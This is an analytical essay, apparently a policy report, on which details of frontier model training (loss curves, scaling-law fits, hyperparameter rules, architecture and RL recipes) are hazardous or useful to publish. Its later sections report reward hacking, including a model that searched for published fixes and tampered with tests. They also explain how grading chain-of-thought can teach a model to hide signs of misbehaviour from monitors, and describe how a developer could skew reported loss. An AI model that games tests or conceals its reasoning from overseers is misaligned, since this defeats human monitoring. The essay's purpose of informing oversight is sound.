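Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses most of what that stage adds. Kaplan's article shows how much it can miss, using scores on a general capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences between OpenAI's models are larger.

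| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from RL, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ranking GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 by pretraining loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

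Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress does not depend on lower loss. He predicted the capability scores of his 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (35% to 75%, allowing for statistical error) therefore did not depend on lower loss. The share may differ for closed models and could rise if developers put more of their effort into RL.

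A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed the last big acceleration in capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best capability scores grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching break in trend. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December, in a note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. A model that reasons well at length can gain on benchmarks while its loss barely changes, so the balance between next-token prediction and long reasoning may have shifted. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

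Having both measures is still much better than having only one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. Others credit AI coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research. If better pretraining were the cause, Anthropic's loss should have started falling faster at about the same time. The published curve is too ambiguous to settle this, but outsiders couldn't attempt the comparison without it.

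### How a developer could manipulate the figure

Ivanov gives an extreme example of how loss can mislead. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be as capable as any other, yet its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to every token with a Z in it. A developer could inflate the loss less obviously by training a model to give a probability of one in a billion to 1% of the tokens in the test. This would add about 0.2 to the average loss, which is more than the improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76.

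A company would want to raise its loss only if a rule restricted models with low loss. To impress investors, it could lower its loss by training on text similar to the test. According to oaoage, the training set-up and test format can shift the result even when no one intends to deceive.

An evaluator could prevent most of this by choosing new test text, keeping it secret and measuring loss per character. The test takes little compute because the model only has to process existing text, but the evaluator would need access to the model from before RL, which companies rarely sell. Ivanov could check 19 open models without any company's help because their parameters are public.

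### What loss and compute reveal together

A falling loss curve shows that pretraining improved. To find out how much of the improvement came from better methods, a forecaster also needs the compute for each model. Suppose that with a developer's old methods, loss followed the equation

L = 0.5 + 0.4 × (C / 10^25)^(−0.1)

where C is training compute in FLOP. (The numbers are invented, but the equation has the same form as the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 report.) The old model used 10^25 FLOP and reached 0.90. Reaching 0.80 with the same methods would have taken about 18 times as much compute. If the new model reached 0.80 with only three times as much, better methods were worth a factor of six. If it used nine times as much, they were worth only a factor of two.

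Forecasters want to use this number to predict the effect of a chip shortage, but neither company has published enough to calculate it. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but it didn't give the compute for any point on its curve. OpenAI published its curve without compute figures.

Even an outsider who knew the exact compute would also need to know the equation relating loss to compute. If the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove were 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the old model still reached a loss of 0.90, the old methods would have needed 58 times as much compute to reach 0.80. The same threefold increase in compute would then imply a 19-fold gain from methods. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing an audited figure for the efficiency gain.

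### How hazardous the curve is to publish

The curve shows a rival roughly how far ahead the developer is, but it doesn't help the rival copy anything, because it contains no data mixture, architecture or training method. Although the loss scales differ, a rival can test GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's other released models against its own to judge how large a given drop in loss is, then estimate how strong the unreleased model at the end of the curve might be. That estimate is probably the most useful thing a rival learns from the curve, and it stops being useful once the model is released.

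The curve could also persuade a company that had lost faith in pretraining to invest in it again. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's figures as evidence from a closed developer that pretraining had not reached a plateau. DeepMind and Google benefited from knowing that GPT-3's approach worked, so this hazard is real. It is smaller here because at least one leading rival, Anthropic, had seen its own loss keep falling and already knew. Publishing the compute used as well would let rivals see how much better their methods could be, but not how to improve them.

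For accountability, the curve is most useful to forecasters. A regulator would struggle to act on a loss of 0.76 alone. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Still, a sudden acceleration is a good reason for a regulator to test new models sooner.

A less revealing curve would be enough to show an acceleration. If a developer multiplied all its losses by one secret number and added another, METR would still have found a 7.1-fold acceleration, because neither step changes the ratio between two slopes. Outsiders could no longer combine the losses with compute to calculate efficiency. The developer could give the original figures to a regulator in confidence, including those for unreleased models, which outsiders usually can't test.

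## Scaling-law fits and rules for setting hyperparameters

A forecaster needs the developer's scaling-law fit, which relates loss to compute, to work out how much of a fall in loss came from better methods. Developers make these fits mainly to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. They use similar rules to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate. These fits and rules are part of the training recipe, which is commonly considered hazardous to publish and of little use to the public.

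### How a developer makes a fit

The developer trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and records each one's final loss. It then finds the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that bring this equation closest to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too few tokens.

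Compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget C, a larger model has to train on less text. Replacing D with C/6N gives

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where a small increase in N lowers one term by as much as it raises the other, which happens at

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the best N grows with the square root of compute, so with 100 times as much compute, the best model has 10 times as many parameters and trains on 10 times as much text. If β is larger than α, more of the extra compute should go into parameters.

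### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an influential early scaling study from OpenAI, concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. Other developers took a similar approach, training models with hundreds of billions of parameters, most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

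Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size on that budget, and the smaller one did better. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it took much less compute to run.

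Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and used losses measured partway through training, when the learning rate was still too high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Many of their models were also small, with under 100 million parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the Chinchilla method under various changes and found its guidance robust.

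*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use train smaller models for longer. The best ratio also depends on the architecture. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on a mixture-of-experts model, puts the best range at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft AI trained the final model on about 860 tokens per active parameter.

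### Recovering a fit from a chart

Hoffmann and colleagues published their constants and a chart of their runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the data from the chart. They converted the PDF into a format that lists the position and colour of every dot. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 runs, left out five outliers and refitted the equation.

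Published: L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Refitted: L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although DeepMind had used 20. The refitted constants give about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in DeepMind's paper. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, so it stopped too early. Rounding also made the published equation less accurate, since rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments that DeepMind's researchers had left in the paper's public source file.

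Reading data off a chart takes some guesswork. A blogger whose post appears on the same page as *Obtaining source code for training LLMs* (2024) repeated the extraction and got model sizes that differed by about 10%. The blogger had assumed that one line on the chart marked 40 billion parameters, but concluded after an exchange with Besiroglu and Erdil that it marked about 39.6 billion, enough to explain the difference. Refitting the equation with the blogger's sizes gave an A of 370 instead of 482, within the refit's margin of error, and barely changed the exponents.

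A developer that considers its fit sensitive therefore has to be careful about which charts it publishes. Someone could use the same method on OpenAI's GPT-4 graph to estimate the exponent and the part of the loss that compute can't remove. The graph sets GPT-4's compute to 1, which hides only the fit's remaining constant.

The refitted equation also gives an estimate of how much compute a worse rule wastes. The table shows four ways to divide Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The last column compares the compute used with what a well-proportioned model would need to reach the same loss.

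| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Compute used, relative to compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted equation | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.0 |
| DeepMind's published equation | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.1 |
| DeepMind's actual choice for Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 |
| Kaplan's rule | 485 billion | 200 billion | 3.4 |

The figure for Kaplan's rule may be too low, because the five outliers had very few tokens per parameter and did much worse than the equation predicts. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule wastes only about 10% of the compute. Its error grows with scale, so a developer that tested it only on small models could easily miss the problem.

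DeepMind's mistake mattered much less, because loss changes slowly near the best split of compute between model size and training data. Nearly all the value of the Chinchilla result came from the rough ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, which can be stated in one sentence. DeepMind would have protected very little by publishing the ratio and withholding the constants.

### Tuning a small model and copying its settings

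Developers must also choose a learning rate, a batch size and other hyperparameters. They can't try many values on a model that takes months to train, and the best values for a small model are often wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple network shifted by about a factor of ten as its layers widened from 256 to 8,192 units. In a wide network, a single training step changes some layers far too much and others hardly at all.

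Their solution has three steps:

1. Set up the large model so that the starting values and learning rate of each layer depend on its width in a prescribed way, called the maximal update parametrization or μP. A training step then changes every layer by a similar amount, whatever the width.
2. Build a much narrower version of the model and try many settings on it.
3. Copy the best settings to the large model without further tuning.

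They tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for settings on a narrower version with about 40 million parameters, and the whole search took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the copied settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and performed about as well as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings, because the rerun mistakenly used a different method of tracking word positions and the researchers trained the new model at higher numerical precision after it kept failing.

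The compute savings were clearer for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter model, which took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Trying them all on BERT-large would have taken 256 full runs. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training failed.

Some settings don't carry over from small training runs to large ones. The best values for weight decay and dropout, which stop a model from memorising its data, depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. The best learning rate also falls as training gets longer. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models and found that the best rate was nearly the same for 5.6 billion total parameters as for 20.7 billion, but fell as the number of training tokens rose. *Rethinking Language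 Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best rate falls as D^−0.32, where D is the number of training tokens. Theorists had derived an exponent of −1/2, but *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds this too steep and uses −1/3, while noting that no well-tested theory predicts the right value.

### Published formulas for the settings

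Other researchers skip the theory and fit formulas to large numbers of runs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at a cost of more than $1 million. Their formulas, known as the Step Law, are

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

The Step Law paper compares its formula with older ones from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, for which 120 hyperparameter combinations had been tried directly. The Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best one found, while the older formulas gave losses more than 0.9% above it. By the refitted Chinchilla equation, making up for a 0.09% difference takes about 2% more compute, and 0.9% takes about a quarter more.

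A formula is of little use to someone who doesn't know how its authors trained their models. With ten times as much text, the Step Law doubles the learning rate, while the D^−0.32 rule roughly halves it. This is probably because Li and colleagues increased the batch size along with the text, whereas the other rule assumes a fixed batch size. Combining the learning rate from one study with the batch size from another could make a developer's model worse. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) adds that the best learning rate depends directly on the optimiser and on how the rate falls during the run.

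Microsoft AI published its settings for a much larger run, so anyone can check how far the Step Law extrapolates. For 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of 29 million tokens, but Microsoft AI used 134 million. Its peak learning rate was 0.0002, while the formula gives 0.00075 using the number of active parameters and 0.00007 using the total. Microsoft AI's settings may not have been the best for loss, since large batches help keep thousands of chips busy. It also ended the run with a higher learning rate than usual because this gave better results after RL, which a formula fitted to pretraining loss would not account for.

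### How much a rival would save

Copying a finished fit saves the cost of the small runs behind it, which is usually low. *Meta Models* (2026) describes 81 runs from the open Marin project's Delphi series, each using between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Together they used less than 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or one four-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run. If the large run costs $200 million, all 81 small runs cost less than $50,000. Even the much larger Step Law study used about 1.4% as many chip-hours as the large run would.

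Microsoft AI's method gives a similar result. The company tests each proposed change on a "ladder" of models of increasing size. At 150 tokens per active parameter, training the four smallest models, which have 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters, would take about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.14% of the main run's compute. Testing 100 changes this way would take 14%, which is substantial. But a rival would avoid that computation by learning which changes worked, not by copying the fit used to measure them.

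The rival would also have to redo much of the work, because a fit depends on the data and architecture. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. A developer that applied the Chinchilla ratio to Microsoft AI's architecture would use only a fifth to a tenth of the tokens it should per active parameter.

Even with the right data and architecture, a simple fit can extrapolate badly. *Meta Models* fitted the Chinchilla equation to the 81 small Delphi runs and used it to predict seven larger ones, of up to 10^23 FLOP. The average error was 0.149, eight times that of the Delphi team's own forecast. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation that cut the error on larger models by about two-thirds in one dataset but barely helped with the runs furthest from the fitted ones.

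Settings that a developer has shown to work at full scale are more valuable than a scaling-law fit. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes its target scale as far beyond earlier research on hyperparameters, but a run of that size takes only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of 10^26 FLOP. A rival relying on one of the older formulas might waste a quarter of its compute, or $50 million on a $200 million run. Most serious rivals would lose far less, because they can do their own tuning. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports a method of predicting the learning rate with which training needs only 2% more compute than it would with the best value. The method's search takes less than a fifth of the compute of a search at full scale.

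Developers have also published full settings from quite large runs. DeepSeek-V3's run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Microsoft AI's used about 6 × 10^24, roughly a sixteenth of 10^26. Another set of ordinary hyperparameters from a leading developer would mostly help inexperienced developers, such as a student in Connor Leahy's position, few of whom have the chips to train a dangerous model.

The Chinchilla result was more hazardous. In 2022, it could have halved the compute needed to match a model like Gopher. Most groups were limited by compute, and anyone could apply its ratio of training text to parameters immediately. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains they could account for to two changes, one of which is this better rule. If a developer discovers today that everyone is dividing compute badly, whether between parameters and text or between pretraining and RL, it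 should be much more careful with that finding than with its learning rate.

### Constants or predictions?

For accountability, the main use of a fit is to predict, before the developer trains a model, what it will be able to do. A regulator or the developer's own safety team could then prepare tests and security. If the finished model did much better than predicted, they would have a good reason to delay wider use until they had tested it further.

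None of this requires the constants. Kaplan and colleagues note that theirs depend on how the model splits text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. An evaluator who knew that A was 482 would still need the developer's test text and several facts about the planned run to calculate anything. The developer could instead give the evaluator the predicted loss and test scores, with a range for each, and report the actual results afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends judging a fit by how well it predicts new runs at the scale where the developer will make decisions.

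The developer has to record the prediction before the run. OpenAI told outsiders about its prediction for GPT-4 only when it announced that the prediction had succeeded, so they couldn't know whether other predictions had failed. If every large developer gave its predictions to a regulator in advance, the regulator would soon know whose were reliable.

Predicting a model's abilities is more useful than predicting its loss, but harder. Small models may all score close to zero on a difficult test, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gets around this by giving the models part of the solution. It measures accuracy with different amounts of help, fits one equation relating accuracy to both compute and help, and uses it to predict how larger models will score with no help. The paper tests this method on mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert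 knowledge. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same problem with small models, so the method might help them too. However, RL can make the final model much stronger than a forecast from pretraining suggests.

Forecasters also use fits to measure compute efficiency. Microsoft AI estimates how much compute its old methods would need to match a new model's loss, then divides that by the compute the new model used, so a result above 1 is an improvement. A company that published such a figure would have to say how it measured compute. One design that Microsoft AI tested scored 1.03 when it counted operations, which is slightly better than the old methods, but 0.82 when it counted training time, which is clearly worse.

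An auditor needs more than the constants to check either kind of figure. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that small choices in fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. An auditor should therefore see the individual runs in confidence and refit the equation. Besiroglu and colleagues needed the points plotted on the chart to trace the fault in DeepMind's constants, which had by then been public for two years.

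## Architecture and reinforcement learning methods

Many of the changes that developers test with scaling-law fits concern the architecture or RL. Both kinds of change can save a lot of compute, which would normally be a strong reason for secrecy, but open developers have already published working versions of both, and outsiders need a few facts about RL to judge whether a model is safe.

### Architectures that save compute

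In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router scores the experts for each token and picks which ones process it. Adding experts therefore barely increases the arithmetic per token. When designing MAI-Thinking-1, its June 2026 model, Microsoft AI tested different numbers of experts on small models that used 8 experts per token. A version with 256 experts needed about 19% more compute to match one with 512, and about 35% more to match one with 1,024. The company chose 512 because it also wanted the model to be efficient to train and run.

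Developers that publish their designs have moved towards similar proportions:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 685 billion | 1 in 19 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 35 billion | 962 billion | 1 in 28 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 1 in 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1 in 33 |

To produce each token, the model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and these fill the chips' memory as the text grows. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores them in compressed form. Microsoft AI instead limits five of every six layers to the last 512 tokens and has each group of ten attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) share one set of keys and values. For a text of 128,000 tokens, these two choices cut the stored data to about a sixtieth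 of what the same network would otherwise need. The saving is especially useful in RL, where the model writes very long answers and memory limits how many it can write at once.

Over three redesigns, Microsoft AI made its pretraining 1.69 times as efficient, partly through changes other than architecture. But utilization fell from 22% to 20%, so chip time fell by a factor of only about 1.5. One redesign raised the number of experts from 192 to 512 and doubled the number of chips, which at first cut utilization from 22% to 16%. New software then raised it to 20%. A rival that copied the design without the software would need about a quarter more chip time.

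### Keeping a large run stable

Other architecture choices prevent failures. At the start of training, attention layers roughly average the earlier tokens together. This makes the representations of different tokens similar, so the router sends too many tokens to the same experts. In an example from Microsoft AI, the busiest expert received four times the average number of tokens. The company reduced this to 1.6 times by setting the attention layers' output to zero at first, so that they take effect gradually. It also uses 32-bit numbers for sensitive calculations such as the router's scores, though it does many large multiplications with 8-bit numbers.

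The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in the loss. The optimiser it used, MuonClip, shrinks the weights that produce attention scores whenever the scores grow too large.

Fixes like these are expensive to discover, even though they are easy to describe, so learning an unpublished one could help a rival more than a modest gain in efficiency would.

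### A reinforcement learning recipe, step by step

In pretraining, the text itself supplies the right answer for every token. In RL, the developer has to supply tasks and a way of scoring attempts. Microsoft AI published an unusually full recipe:

1. Build the tasks. For software engineering, the company started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. It narrowed them to 4.87 million that came with tests and a description of the problem, and turned 265,617 of those into working environments, each a copy of a software project with something to fix. It also collected more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and 160,000 programming puzzles.
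2. Generate attempts. The model first tries each problem 16 times. If it succeeds in 5% to 80% of these attempts, it makes 128 more. The company drops problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, because they teach it little.
3. Grade the attempts. For mathematics, a program or an AI judge compares the answer with the correct one. For software, tests that failed before the human programmer's fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. For helpfulness and style, the company uses AI judges and a reward model trained on human preferences.
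4. Update the model to make successful attempts more likely.
5. Send the new parameters to the chips that generate attempts, and repeat. The company discards attempts from versions of the model more than eight updates old.

The update rule is a modified form of GRPO, a method from DeepSeek. It compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

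Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit called a clip stops one update from changing a token's probability too much. Microsoft AI adjusts this limit automatically to keep the model's answers varied, and adds an outer limit because rare, extreme changes had destabilised training.

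In the company's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts and only 768 updated the model.

### DeepSeek-R1's method

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler recipe. DeepSeek applied RL to the pretrained version of V3 without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. In each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

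The result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, starting with a few thousand conversational examples and alternating between RL and fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version, gives scores for each stage. The finished R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. On the AIME it scored 79.8%, barely more than R1-Zero, so the simpler RL used for R1-Zero was enough for the mathematics.

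### Predicting the results of more RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether developers can predict the results of RL as they predict pretraining loss. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and fitted the equation

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

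Here R(C) is the model's success rate on held-out problems after C chip-hours of RL, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. A is the ceiling R(C) approaches as compute grows, M is the number of chip-hours that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.6, M = 2,000 and B = 1 (invented values), the model would solve 45% of the problems after 2,000 chip-hours, 54% after 8,000 and 58% after 32,000.

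The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Many of the choices they tested, such as how to average the loss, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disturbs training. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

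This complicates the hazard test, which measures how much compute a detail would save. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of compute would bring the worse recipe to 0.61. Yet when Khatri and colleagues removed the same fix from their best recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well. How much such a detail would help a rival therefore depends on the rest of the rival's recipe.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most RL runs end long before any plateau, so a simpler equation, in which the success rate rises with the logarithm of compute, fits them well too. In mathematics, both equations reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable for coding and planning. A developer could use the first half of a run to predict the second half, but these results give little support for predicting a run ten times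 as large.

### Do the tasks matter more than the update rule?

Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough compute. Microsoft AI's experience also suggests that tasks and graders matter more than the update rule. It used the same basic recipe to train separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for software, and for helpfulness and safety, changing mainly the tasks and rewards. It then combined them into one model.

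The benchmark scores that Microsoft AI reports fit this explanation. MAI-Thinking-1 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, scoring 52.8% against 53.4%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 46.0% against 65.4%. Microsoft AI had built a large set of environments for fixing software and none specifically for command-line work. The models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

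Khatri and colleagues rank the loss function and numerical precision among the most important choices. But they used one set of about 53,000 mathematics problems for most of their experiments, so their study can't show how much improving the tasks would have helped. The update rule probably matters most until training is stable, and the tasks and graders matter more after that.

The tasks are also harder to copy from a report than the training method. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, update rule and main settings, but only samples of its data. Microsoft AI explains how it built its software environments, but a rival would still have to build and test them, a process that only 5.5% of Microsoft AI's 4.87 million candidates passed.

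### How hazardous these methods are to publish

Publishing a method helps a rival only as far as the method improves on the best one already public. For ordinary architecture choices, that improvement is probably small. A leading developer that confirmed its model uses about 1 in 30 of its parameters per token would tell rivals little that they couldn't learn from the table above. Another variant of GRPO would save them little too. Repeating Khatri and colleagues' entire study would cost $1.2 million at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for the H100. The study used newer chips, which cost more, but the total would still be around 1% of the cost of a $200 million run.

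Outsiders can't measure how much better a developer's private methods are than public ones, but the developer can, by training the same small model with the best public recipe and with its own. If its own recipe takes 10% less compute to reach the same performance, publishing it would do little harm. A method that reaches a much higher performance ceiling, or that makes RL work on tasks nobody can grade reliably, deserves much more caution.

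RL details can also help groups that could never pretrain a frontier model. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% as many as pretraining, which would cost $300,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A small group with suitable tasks and graders could download an open model and train it further for about that much. A ready-made set of environments for training models to break into computer systems would therefore be considerably more hazardous than the update rule used with it, even if a rival company would find the update rule more interesting.

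### Whether graders read the model's reasoning

Some facts about RL are useful to the public and take only a sentence to publish, which makes them exceptions to the common view that recipes have little public value. The clearest example is whether a developer grades a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out those signs and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company has shown this can happen and has a policy against grading reasoning directly.

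Anthropic's long system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a safety report released with a model) did not address the question in 2025. Developers have since disclosed much more:

| Developer and model | What happened to the reasoning in RL | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: R1 | DeepSeek rewarded consistent language and graded the content for safety | Yes |
| Microsoft AI: MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft AI penalised non-English words | Yes |
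| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | Graders had access to it | Unclear |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | The reward function had access to it in about 8% of episodes (attempts at a task) | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini | Graders had access to it in some runs | No |

The Anthropic entries come from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, in which the AI safety group Redwood Research summarizes Anthropic's risk reports and system cards. Anthropic had also made a much smaller error with Opus 4.6. OpenAI found its errors by scanning past runs with a new automated system. OpenAI saw no clear decline in how well people could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

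Disclosing only whether rewards were applied to a model's reasoning isn't quite enough, because they can shape it in different ways. Microsoft AI penalised non-English words because mixed-language reasoning went along with unstable training. This penalty probably makes the reasoning easier for people to read and does little to encourage concealment. DeepSeek's safety grading is more worrying. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company graded only the final summary for helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but graded both the summary and the reasoning for harmful content. A model trained this way could learn to stop writing harmful thoughts without losing the tendency behind them.

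The most useful disclosure would therefore give the share of episodes in which a grader could read the reasoning, and say what that grader graded. An evaluator could use this to decide how far to trust a model whose reasoning looks harmless. Even a share of zero would not guarantee that the reasoning is revealing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that exposure to graders is not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. For example, a model may sometimes do its thinking in the final answer, which graders do read, and the habits it learns there may carry over into its reasoning.

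An inspector could check such a claim with little effort. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of all examples contained reasoning, the chance of finding none in that sample would be about 1 in 4,000. This check would not have caught the smaller Opus 4.6 error, which affected less than 0.01% of samples. To detect rare errors, a developer can alter only the reasoning in many stored attempts and see whether the reward changes.

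### What the rewards encouraged

A reward that works as intended can still teach a model the wrong lesson. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Someone who knows what a developer rewarded, and in what settings, can test for mistakes like this.

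Microsoft AI disclosed that its model cheated on software tasks by searching the internet for the published fix, looking for the fix in the project's saved history, and tampering with the tests. The company restricted internet access, removed the later history and restored the test files before grading, but says some kinds of tampering are still hard to prevent. An evaluator who knows this can check whether the finished model tampers with tests in other settings. A rival could use this list to improve its own training, but mostly by making its models cheat less.

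The company also found that its reward model gave middling or better scores to 87.8% of the responses that broke its safety policy. It therefore gives the lowest possible reward to any response its safety judge marks as a violation, however well written. Developers should be more careful about publishing the exact instructions for a safety judge, since an attacker could search them for gaps. Knowing that safety overrides the other rewards is enough for most purposes.

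### Whether the model trained on its tests

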